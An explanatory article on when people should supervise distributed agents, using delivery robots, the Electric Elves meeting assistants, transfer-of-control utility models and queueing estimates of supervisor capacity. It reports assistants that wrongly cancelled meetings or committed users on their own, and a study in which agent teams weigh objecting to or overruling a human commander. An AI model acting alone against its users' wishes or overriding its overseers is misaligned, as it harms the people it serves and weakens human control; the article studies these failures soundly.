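# Human Supervision or Autonomous Cooperation: When People Can Stay in the Loop of Distributed Agent Systems

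## The choice between supervising agents and letting them coordinate alone

An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A distributed agent system is a group of agents that share a task but act in different places or processes, with no central controller that has all the information and makes all the decisions. Delivery robots, drones and software assistants can all work this way. Anyone who runs such a system must decide what part people play while it operates. One option is supervision, in which people make decisions at key points and the agents act on them. The other is to make the task simple enough for the agents to coordinate without people in its daily running.

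Delivery robots illustrate the choice. The City of Boston describes them as small ground robots that carry food or other cargo and usually either drive themselves or are controlled remotely by a person watching through their cameras. In a hypothetical city, 200 of these robots share the pavements and five people are on call to help. For comparison, Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that Glendale, California, adopted a one-year pilot in September 2026 for two operators with 30 robots each.

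Suppose three things happen within the same minute. Two robots meet on a pavement too narrow for both. A third finds that builders have closed the pavement and the only way round is along the road. A fourth knocks over a pedestrian. Each case needs a decision, and there is no reason to expect one arrangement to suit all three.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary owes much to the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much people take part in their actions, and Human Rights Watch (2013) set those categories beside the US Defense Department's own terms. Carried over to agents in general, the categories are:

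- **Human in the loop:** an action waits until a person has decided or approved it.
- **Human on the loop:** agents act on their own while a person watches and can step in.
- **Human out of the loop:** agents act with no human input at all. Where several agents coordinate with one another in this way, the term is autonomous cooperation.

The supervisor is the person who approves, advises or interrupts. In the example, the robot at the building site has a human in the loop if it stops and sends its camera pictures to one of the five people, who allows or forbids the detour. It has a human on the loop if it sets off along the road while someone watches and can stop it. The two robots on the narrow pavement cooperate autonomously if both follow a rule for which one backs up.

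Usage varies, so the label alone doesn't reliably show what people do. The Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision, which Human Rights Watch would classify as "human-on-the-loop." In machine learning, "human in the loop" often means that people label data or give feedback for training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase as it now applies to AI agents to machine learning, aviation and autonomous weapons.

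A safe default is the action an agent takes when no decision arrives, such as stopping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) links this bias to systems that have worked reliably in the past. For example, someone who has approved 300 harmless detours may well approve the next one without looking at the traffic. Experiments have measured this bias in people who supervise robots and software.

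### Technical and political conditions

Paul Scerri, Katia Sycara and Milind Tambe, early researchers on mixed teams of agents and people, gave two grounds for handing a decision to a person, each with its own conditions. Some decisions must go to people "for moral or political reasons", and others should go to people because people are better at making them.

If supervision is meant to produce better decisions, the supervisor must be able to make them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and that approval becomes largely formal without these. The paper is not about pavements, but its requirements fit them well. For the five people on call, four technical conditions must be met.

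- **Someone is reachable.** A robot may lose its connection, or all five may be busy. The agent may not even know which. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, point out that an agent which hands over a decision by email cannot tell whether anyone has read the message.
- **That person has the information.** The camera may show the builders' barrier but not the bus coming up behind.
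- **The person is competent.** This condition can fail slowly. Mitchell and her co-authors revive an argument that Bainbridge made in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less practice and awareness its operators keep for the moment when they must intervene.
- **The answer comes in time.** Each of the five covers 40 robots. If every robot needed a person for 90 seconds in each hour, the requests would add up to 300 minutes, which is all the working time the five have.

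Political conditions concern who has the right to decide, who answers for harm, and whose job is at stake. After the collision with the pedestrian, software might be able to work out whether the robot should stay or move off, but the injured person, the operator and the city may still want a human to make that decision and answer for it. San José was still drafting rules for such cases in August 2026. World Journal's *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路 引發公共安全爭議* reports that officials planned to require permits and proof of insurance, and to have operators cover the city's legal costs and liabilities from robot operations.

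Jobs were a prominent part of the case for human supervision in Minneapolis. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reported that on October 1, 2026 the city council voted 7–6 to require a "human monitor" in every driverless taxi, with a driving licence and immediate access to steering, braking and acceleration. The mayor could still veto the measure. Robin Wonsley, one of its leading supporters, defended it as a way to protect public safety and shield immigrant workers from automation, while the robotaxi company Waymo called it a de facto ban, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Evidence that the cars drive well would address only Wonsley's safety argument. Such a rule also settles by law the technical question of how many people the vehicles need, because it requires one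 person in each vehicle regardless of what the vehicle can do.

The decisions that people can supervise well are not always the ones that require a person. A skilled supervisor may be available for a decision that nobody minds leaving to a machine. The problem is harder when law or politics reserves a decision for a person but no person can make it properly. Adding an approval button does not solve that problem, so the operator has to slow the task down, hire more people, run fewer robots or forbid the action.

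### Why several agents are harder than one

When a person is slow to answer a single agent, the delay mostly affects that agent's own task, but in a group the other agents carry on and the delay spreads. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe met this problem in the Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had an assistant, named Friday, that could reschedule their meetings. In an early version, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the answer, while the other people due at the meeting had already turned up and were wasting their time.

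The wait cost is the loss to the whole group for each moment that a decision is pending. Cutting the wait short can also do harm. When the researchers set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, one Friday assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The researchers eventually had agents plan a sequence of handovers in advance, with time limits and ways to gain more time.

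A robot that stops on the pavement to wait for a supervisor blocks the robots behind it, and some of them turn into side streets, where they meet others. If the robot keeps moving, even a sound answer may be out of date, because the street no longer matches the picture on the supervisor's screen. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) describes a proposed Florida ordinance with a general pavement limit of 8 mph. At that speed, a robot covers about 35 metres in ten seconds.

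No one sees the whole state of the system either. Each robot sees through its own cameras, and each supervisor sees only the few robots that have sent requests. One supervisor could send a robot along the closed road from the north while a colleague sends another from the south, and each decision would look reasonable on its own. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes similar failures among software agents. Agents may interpret the same instruction differently or have conflicting goals, as when a customer service agent offers refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with such interactions, so testing each agent alone does not predict how the group will behave.

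This is a reason to watch the group as well as its members. It does not clearly justify more human approvals, because a supervisor who rules on one robot at a time has the same narrow view as the robot. Robots that share their positions with one another may avoid the clash on the closed road more reliably than two people in separate conversations. Using several agents can also make a system easier to limit. IMDA notes that designers can give each specialised agent its own tools and permissions, whereas a single agent would need access to many.

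### Why people cannot approve everything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It accepts that human involvement is important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, such as in finance, healthcare or policing, but calls a human in the loop "often impractical" for three reasons. Decisions sometimes come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. Human bias and error can make matters worse, because errors compound. People also tend to trust AI systems too much.

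These reasons matter more in some tasks than in others. A delivery robot can stop at a barrier and give a person a minute to decide what it should do. When a child runs in front of it, it cannot wait for a person, so a remote supervisor would be no use. For most of the remaining decisions, the five people are limited by the number of requests they have to handle, and it is a bigger worry that they will be tired or too trusting than that they will be slow.

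### A choice for each decision

Whether people should supervise the robots is therefore too coarse a question. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) argues that people cannot intervene continuously, because this would cancel the efficiency gained from automation. In its design, an organisation specifies when a decision goes to a person, who that person is, what they may do (approve, correct or only watch) and which channel carries the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

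Dayos, a company, has applied this method to its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's framework, it scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to an agent that needs only the requesting user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This is the company's own account, so it illustrates the method but does not test whether it works.

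The same scoring works for some of the robots' decisions. A stand-off on a narrow pavement is common, minor and easy to undo, so a fixed rule will do. The detour along the road could end badly, but the robot can wait, so a supervisor can decide. When a child is in front of the robot, the criteria conflict. The possible harm is severe and irreversible, which favours a human decision, but there is no time for one.

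People still have to exercise judgement in that last case, but they do it earlier, when engineers choose how hard the robot brakes and how fast it may travel near pedestrians and others. Taking a person out of operation may also shift judgement to other people, such as commissioners. The Miami-Dade proposal would lower the speed limit to 6 mph in designated busy areas, require robots to yield to pedestrians and limit idling on the pavement to 30 minutes. Under such rules, commissioners and engineers have already made choices that a supervisor might otherwise make street by street.

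Making judgements in advance leaves time to consult people and test the rule, and nobody has to stay alert through thousands of routine approvals. But designers cannot see the particular case, so even a safe default depends on a guess about where it will apply. A robot that stops on a wide pavement does no harm, but one that stops on a wheelchair ramp shuts someone out. The ordinance's sponsor, Micky Steinberg, wants the rules to come back to the commissioners with a report after one year because, according to WLRN, the industry is changing so fast. Users of the Electric Elves wanted a say once the system was running, and the researchers added constraints that let them forbid or require particular actions by an agent.

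### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical models can show when asking a person is worthwhile, given how quickly people answer, how well they decide and how much harm waiting does, but not whether real supervisors behave as assumed. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for example by giving one group of supervisors more robots than another, but they usually involve short sessions and artificial tasks.

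Records of deployed systems can reveal problems that both of these miss. Early tests of the Electric Elves were promising, but dramatic failures appeared once the system ran around the clock. One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. But operators choose what to publish. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots, has not disclosed how often its robots need remote help or how many robots each supervisor covers, according to BTW Media.

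Laws, council votes and surveys are good evidence of what a public body requires or what people want, but weak evidence that a requirement prevents harm. In Minneapolis, council member Elizabeth Shaffer objected that the people who wrote the ordinance had refused to wait for a full research report before the vote.

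## A model of when to ask a person and how long to wait

An agent that faces a hard decision can make it alone, hand it to a person, or hand it over for a limited time and then take it back. Scerri and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare these options after simpler rules had failed in their office assistants, the Electric Elves. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that the project was about coordination among software agents, and that the problem of how much each agent should decide alone came up unexpectedly.

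### Why a fixed time limit failed

The first version of the Friday assistant learned from its user. When a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two sets of branching rules, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask.

Neither set accounted for the harm a slow answer did to the user's colleagues, which led to the indefinite waits. The five-minute limit made the assistant act alone in the very cases where it had learned to leave the decision to its user. As a result, one Friday assistant canceled the weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

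Other failures were unrelated to the limit. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. The assistant that delayed a meeting almost 50 times had learned its rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else. One long delay would have been better than dozens of short ones, but an assistant would have had to plan several steps ahead to work that out.

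### The parts of the model

Scerri and colleagues call a planned sequence of such steps a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H for giving the decision to the human and A for letting the agent make it, with any time limit in brackets. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides for itself if none comes. A alone means the agent decides without asking, and H alone means it asks and waits without limit.

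A designer needs to know four things to compare strategies. The first is the quality of each decider's decisions, which depends on how likely mistakes are and how much harm they do. An agent that is nearly always right can still rate poorly if its rare mistakes are disastrous. The second is the probability of a reply at each moment. Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computers, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when asked whether they would give a talk.

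The third is the wait cost, which never falls as time passes and stops growing at some deadline, when the harm from delay is complete. The last, D, is any action the agent can take to gain more time. For example, Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes. This caused a one-time annoyance, but afterwards the wait cost grew as slowly as if it were 15 minutes earlier.

Leaving D aside, the expected utility of a strategy, meaning its average value over everything that might happen, is

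EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is the wait cost built up by then. For H(5)A, the calculation uses the person's decision quality for replies in the first five minutes. If there is no reply by then, it uses the agent's decision quality minus the wait cost for five minutes.

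The agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds what the person's better judgement would add. If the loss grows at a steady rate and a reply is just as likely in the next minute as it was in the last, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because its prospects are the same as when it asked. A time limit makes sense only if those prospects worsen, for example because the loss starts to grow faster or because a long silence suggests that nobody is there.

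### A worked example

The delivery robot in the earlier example finds the pavement closed and could go round by the road. The following numbers are invented. The robot's own decision is worth 6 points on average, a supervisor's 10, and no decision 0. Each minute of waiting loses half a point because other robots are stuck behind, and the loss stops growing after 20 minutes.

The supervisor is present with probability 0.7, but the robot cannot tell whether anyone is there. If the supervisor is present, the reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of two minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next moment does not depend on how long the robot has already waited. If the supervisor is absent, no reply ever comes.

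If the robot decides at once, it gets 6. If it asks and waits without limit, the result depends on whether the supervisor is present. If the supervisor is present, the robot gets 10 but loses an average of 1 to waiting, which leaves 9. If the supervisor is absent, it gets no decision and loses the full 10 to waiting. The average is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3, so asking is much worse than not asking, even though the supervisor decides better.

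H(5)A does better than either. When the supervisor is present, a reply comes within five minutes 92% of the time, and the robot averages 8.75, including the times it gives up too early. When the supervisor is absent, the robot gets the 6 it would get by acting alone, minus 2.5 for the wait, or 3.5. The supervisor is present 70% of the time, so the overall average is 0.7 × 8.75 + 0.3 × 3.5, or about 7.2.

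With a limit of T minutes, the expected value is 8.1 − 2.1e^(−T/2) − 0.15T. It peaks at 7.22 when the limit is about 3.9 minutes, compared with 7.18 at five minutes. In this example, having a limit matters far more than setting it exactly right.

The 3.9-minute limit follows from what the robot can infer from silence. A supervisor who is there replies at a rate of one answer per two minutes, and an answer improves the decision by 4 points, so waiting gains 2 points a minute on average. Waiting also loses half a point a minute, whether or not anyone is there. It is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability that someone is there is above 25%. That probability starts at 70%, falls with every minute of silence and reaches 25% after 3.9 minutes. By the same reasoning, if supervisors are available less than 25% of the time, the robot should decide at once without asking.

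Gaining extra time can help more than fine-tuning the limit. If the robot can spend five minutes in a wide entrance where it blocks nobody, it can wait that long without penalty. Its expected value then rises to about 8.6, so the manoeuvre is worth up to 1.35 points. Scerri and colleagues found that such an action helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. The extra time passes without an answer when the chance is low, and it isn't needed when the chance is high because the answer would have come soon anyway.

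### The price of forbidding the agent to decide

Some laws forbid agents from making certain decisions. Suppose such a law covers the detour, so a robot that has no answer may only stop somewhere safe, which is worth 2 points.

| Strategy | Robot may decide | Robot may only stop |
|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Asks and waits without limit | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Asks and waits up to five minutes | 7.18 | 5.75 |
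| Asks and waits for the best length of time | 7.22 (3.9 minutes) | 5.76 (5.6 minutes) |

In this example, the rule lowers the best result by nearly 1.5 points, from about 7.2 to about 5.8. Even with the best time limit, the robot now does slightly worse than one that makes every such decision alone. It also has reason to wait longer, because its alternative is worse. Asking is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-eight chance that somebody is there.

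The loss from the rule falls to about half a point if a supervisor is present 90% of the time instead of 70%, and to zero if one is always present. An authority that reserves a decision for people can therefore greatly reduce the loss by requiring enough people on call. The calculation leaves out any value people place on keeping the decision away from a machine. Anyone who puts that value above 1.5 points should accept the rule even if a supervisor is present only 70% of the time.

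### How the method worked in the office

Scerri and colleagues applied the model by replacing Friday's learned rules with a Markov decision process, which lists the situations an agent can be in, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward or penalty for doing so. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. Each meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left, the user's location and the number of earlier delays. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty, which ruled out anything like the 50 delays.

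The values the researchers calculated for Friday follow the same pattern as the robot example. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once was worth 14.8, waiting without limit was worth −277, and asking first with a time limit was worth 41.9. Also allowing Friday to delay the meeting raised the last value only to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting at once, because the user was so unlikely to reply in time.

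Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes themselves. The serious errors of the first version did not recur. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

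This is better evidence than a simulation could give, because actual colleagues were waiting in meeting rooms. But the users belonged to the group that had built the system, and there was no second group using a simpler rule for comparison. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant treated them as late and postponed the meeting, so the system ran smoothly partly because people adapted to it. Users also felt that they had less privacy, because the system tracked them and posted their whereabouts on a web page.

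The researchers then varied the costs in the model and counted the situations in which an assistant would ask. The count was highest when changing the plan had a moderate cost. When a delay has almost no cost, the assistant can order one without asking, because a mistake does little harm. When the cost is very high, it can safely rule out a delay. It is unsure only between these extremes, where the user's opinion is useful.

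Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced the same rise and fall, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty is very high, the assistant acts alone despite its poor judgement, because waiting for a user who might not answer is too risky. An agent may therefore be right not to hand over a high-stakes decision if what is at stake is time.

Not every task needs such elaborate planning. In randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 deciders, the best strategy had more than one step in 70% of cases. But when waiting did very little harm, it was usually enough to give the decision to the best decider and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent usually gave the best decider a brief chance to respond and then acted. The group also used Friday to choose presenters for its research meetings, where the harm from waiting and the reply times hardly varied. For this task, the researchers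 replaced the whole planner with three lines of code, which closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the planner had.

Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with an experiment by Goodrich and others on remotely operated robots, in which performance fell less for the more autonomous robots when their operator neglected them. The model gave curves of the same shape. This supports the model only modestly, because Scerri's team knew the results when they chose how to represent each robot.

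### Many decisions at once

The model considers one decision at a time and ignores other agents' requests to the same person. Its designers acknowledged that the more decisions a user receives, the less likely the user is to answer any of them promptly. In the robot example, the 0.7 would fall as more robots asked.

Suppose 80 air vehicles share two commanders, and 100 decisions come up during a mission but the commanders have time for only 20. The agents then have to manage without an answer in four out of five cases, so their default behavior may matter more than how well the commanders judge.

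Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, drop the assumption of a single decision. In their leading example, a manager has several AI agents, each handling a purchase that is missing one specification. An agent can search old orders for the specification, ask the manager, or continue with work that does not depend on it. The manager checks in only occasionally and answers at most one question at a time.

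They prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always be right, because the best question to answer next depends on which others are waiting. They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner than an agent with none, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. A rule that lets an agent ask only when it is stuck would waste that time. An agent that has asked should also be able to keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer, which frees the manager to help another agent.

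Finding an exact solution takes too long for large groups, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut that works out how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the manager. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each, the shortcut's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% lower on average than that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest cost in a smaller trial with real language-model agents.

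These savings depend on Wang and colleagues' assumption that a central controller sees every agent's situation and decides who asks, who searches and whom the manager answers. Software agents running on one person's computer can have such a controller, but robots with patchy connections often can't. They would have to use their own unanswered questions to estimate how busy the supervisor is.

### Knowing how good the person is

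Every calculation so far depends on knowing how good the deciders are. In the robot example, suppose the supervisor's decisions are worth 7 points instead of 10, perhaps because the camera does not show the oncoming traffic. A robot that still asks and waits up to 3.9 minutes then averages 5.4, less than it would get by deciding alone. With that time limit, asking is better than deciding alone only if the supervisor's decisions are worth about 8 or more. Misjudging the supervisor's availability has a similar effect. If the supervisor is there only 20% of the time, the same robot averages about 5.

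Friday's designers assumed that a user who answered would answer correctly. That is reasonable when the question is whether the user will come to a meeting, but much less so in an emergency, when a commander may see the whole city without knowing what each fire engine is facing. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, objected that earlier planning had "assumed the infallibility of human decisions", and reported that human advice had sometimes made agent teams perform worse in disaster simulations.

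As a remedy, the researchers added a step to the strategy. When the agents expect a human decision to do substantial harm, they can try to resolve the disagreement if enough time is left before the deadline. The researchers tested this with six simulated fire engines and a simulated commander, who had 8.7 seconds before the fires got out of control. Teams that weighed whether to object saved more buildings than those that always obeyed or always overruled the commander. This advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve.

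Schurr and colleagues had to assume how often an objection would be useful, and they chose half the time. A designer who cannot say how good the supervisor is will also struggle to say how often the agents are right to object, so the difficulty remains. The experiment also doesn't show whether a real commander could settle anything in a few seconds.

### Knowing when to ask

The agent must also have a fair estimate of its own competence, or it cannot compare its decision with the person's. A simple substitute for this estimate is to count failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model that gives up on a sub-task after a set number of steps and asks for human help after more than three such failures in a row. The designers chose three after trying different limits, as a compromise between completing difficult tasks and bothering people unnecessarily.

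Such a rule is easy to build and needs no probabilities, but it leaves out the wait cost and the chance that anyone will answer. It also works only when an agent gets stuck. The Friday that cancelled the meeting with the division director was not stuck, because it had a rule that gave it an answer, but the answer was wrong. An agent that makes this kind of mistake will keep acting alone when it most needs to ask.

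The constraints that Friday's users could set handled some of these cases in advance. One stopped an assistant from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if colleagues had already been told about the user's attendance. Others kept it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Such constraints don't depend on the agent's assessment of itself, but people have to foresee where it will go wrong. Scerri and colleagues combined all the users' constraints into a set of ten different ones, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations from consideration. No single user had been able or willing to supply that many, and the assistant still had to rely on its own estimates in the remaining situations.

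## How many agents one person can supervise

The worked example for a single robot assumed a 70% chance that a supervisor is available, but in a real fleet that chance falls as more robots request help. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once. A short formula gives a first estimate of fan-out, and queueing theory shows how long robots wait as a fleet approaches that limit.

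### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can run unattended, on average, before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs, on average, to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, find the limit by fitting one into the other. While the first robot runs unattended, the supervisor has NT minutes for other robots, and each of them takes IT minutes. The supervisor can therefore fit in NT/IT other robots, plus the first one:

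FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each delivery robot needs a person's help once an hour for 1.2 minutes. Each robot then runs unattended for 58.8 minutes, during which the person has time to help 58.8/1.2 = 49 others, so fan-out is 50. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, get the same result from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up, IT/(NT + IT). Here that share is 1.2/60, or 2%, so one person can supervise 50 robots.

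An operator can raise fan-out without improving the service. Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so a lower standard lengthens it and raises fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also raises fan-out, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

Interaction time is also hard to measure because most of the effort is mental, and a log of mouse clicks does not show when someone is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead use the formula to calculate interaction effort from measured fan-out. If a supervisor could manage only 25 of the delivery robots, each request would be taking 60/25 = 2.4 minutes, regardless of the time logged.

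For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. Suppose one robot is crossing a crowded square and needs help after every three minutes on its own, while four others on quiet streets need help once an hour. Each intervention takes 1.2 minutes. The supervisor would be busy only about 37% of the time, yet the team fails the test because helping the other four in a row would take 4.8 minutes, longer than the first robot can be left alone. The test is strict, since all four will rarely need help at once, but it shows that a light average workload does not guarantee prompt help.

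### Time spent waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that robots need help one after another and that the supervisor always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an agent spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Agents wait partly because the supervisor is busy with another agent and partly because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. A robot also waits while the supervisor works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that. If each delivery robot waits 40 seconds for its turn, fan-out falls from 50 to about 32. If the supervisor also takes two minutes to notice each problem, fan-out falls to 16. When Cummings and Mitchell applied this correction for waiting to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, estimated capacity dropped by 36% to 67%, mostly because people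 had not noticed that an aircraft needed them.

The corrected figure is the fleet size at which an average of one robot at any moment is either getting help or waiting for it. It is not a limit on workload, because a robot in a queue uses none of the supervisor's time. The waiting time also grows with the fleet, so predicting it requires a model of the queue.

### Commands to one robot and to many

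Fan-out applies only when robots need separate attention. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis use notation from computer science to express how a person's effort grows with the number of robots, n.

- **Constant effort, O(1):** one command covers the whole group, as when a supervisor marks a flooded district on the map and every robot avoids it.
- **Proportional effort, O(n):** each robot needs its own decision, such as whether it may take a detour. Twice as many robots need twice as much attention, and an operator can add supervisors to match.
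- **Faster than proportional effort, O(>n):** the supervisor must coordinate the robots by hand, so each instruction creates a need for others.

Sycara and Lewis illustrate the last class with two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator must move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. Delivery robots stuck facing each other in an alley pose a similar problem, since none can leave until another moves. If any two robots might get in each other's way, the number of possible conflicts rises from 10 with 5 robots to 45 with 10 robots. Extra supervisors help less here, because they would have to coordinate with one another too.

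Group commands avoid this growth, but the robots must be able to carry them out together without further help. Sycara and Lewis also warn that designers fix much of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes that behaviour hard to change during operation. A supervisor can easily send a whole swarm to a new place, but may have no command for a situation that nobody foresaw.

### Five supervisors and 200 robots

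Suppose the five supervisors share one queue, and whoever is free takes the next request. The 200 robots send 200 requests an hour at 1.2 minutes each, which is 240 minutes of work. The supervisors have 300 minutes between them, so requests take up 80% of their time (their utilisation), and four of the five are busy on average.

Robots still have to wait, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new request finds everyone busy. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate and that handling times are exponentially distributed. With c supervisors, of whom an average of a are busy, the probability is

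P = B/(S + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

For a = 4 and c = 5, B is (1,024/120) × 5 = 42.67 and S is 34.33, so P = 42.67/77 = 0.554. The mean wait is P × IT/(c − a) = 0.554 × 1.2/1 = 0.665 minutes, or about 40 seconds. Handling takes another 1.2 minutes, so a robot gets its answer in 1.9 minutes on average, close to the two minutes assumed in the earlier example.

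If the operator adds 40 robots and no staff, the work rises to 288 minutes an hour and utilisation to 96%. Now a = 4.8, B = 530.8 and S = 57.9, so P = 0.902. The mean wait is 0.902 × 1.2/0.2, or about 5.4 minutes. Making the fleet 20% larger makes the mean wait eight times as long. After 3.9 minutes, the best time limit for a robot in the earlier example, 2% of requests would still be in the queue with 200 robots and 47% with 240.

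Erlang C overstates the increase because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are waiting, when a waiting robot cannot send another request. Allowing for this gives mean waits of about 33 seconds for 200 robots and 1.9 minutes for 240, so the wait still more than triples. The queue grows more slowly than Erlang C predicts only because more robots are standing still.

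The wait also depends on how the supervisors divide the work. If each of the five answered only their own 40 robots, utilisation would still be 80%, but the mean wait would rise from 40 seconds to 4.8 minutes, because some supervisors would be idle while robots queued for a colleague.

Even 200 robots may be too many for five people. Cummings and Mitchell report that several studies found significantly worse performance when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, each person could supervise 35 of these robots, so five people could supervise 175.

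### Requests that arrive together

Robots in the same area often need help for the same reason. A burst water main, a football crowd or a failed mobile network can stop dozens of them within a minute. Such correlated requests violate Erlang C's assumption that requests arrive independently.

If 100 of the 200 robots request help at once, they create 100 × 1.2 = 120 minutes of work. Five people need 24 minutes to finish it, and the average robot waits nearly 12. Meanwhile, the other 100 robots and those already helped continue to make requests at their usual rate, so as a rough estimate, the queue takes about an hour to return to normal. Answering all 100 requests within five minutes would take 24 supervisors.

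Such an event barely changes the average workload. If the fleet runs 12 hours a day, it sends 876,000 ordinary requests a year. A burst of 100 every month would add 1,200, or about 0.14%, so an operator who planned staffing from the yearly total would see no reason to hire more people.

When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, requests for confirmation from driverless taxis piled up, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Stanford CIS, the law school's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An event that affects many vehicles at once can therefore force staff to coordinate them by hand instead of handling each request separately, and the effort this takes grows faster than the number of vehicles.

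Large fleets can be especially vulnerable to simultaneous requests for help. When requests are independent, their ups and downs partly cancel out, so a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff. By the Erlang C formula, 2,000 robots would need only 42 supervisors, rather than 50, to keep the mean wait to about 24 seconds. But if half of that fleet asked for help at once, the queue would take 29 minutes to clear, longer than in the small fleet, because there would be fewer supervisors per robot.

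Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model staffing for a remote support system in which requests arrive in batches. When a car is unsure what to do, it generates several possible versions of the next few moments and sends them to different people at the same time. They base staffing on the probability that demand exceeds the number of people available, rather than on the average load. For large batches, staff must grow in proportion to batch size to keep that probability constant, so the savings from scale disappear. They still find remote support far more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

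### What different remedies change

An operator with 240 robots and five supervisors has several ways to shorten the queue. The table uses Erlang C for normal running and assumes that staff do nothing else during a burst.

| Change | Mean wait in normal running | Time to answer 100 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Each robot asks every 72 minutes instead of every 60 | 40 seconds | 24 minutes |
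| Each request takes 1 minute instead of 1.2 | 33 seconds | 20 minutes |
| A sixth supervisor | 31 seconds | 20 minutes |
| One command answers all 100 requests | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The first three changes all reduce utilisation to 80% and work about equally well in normal operation. None of them helps much during a burst. A group command does help, but only if the same answer is right for all 100 robots and they can carry it out without getting in each other's way.

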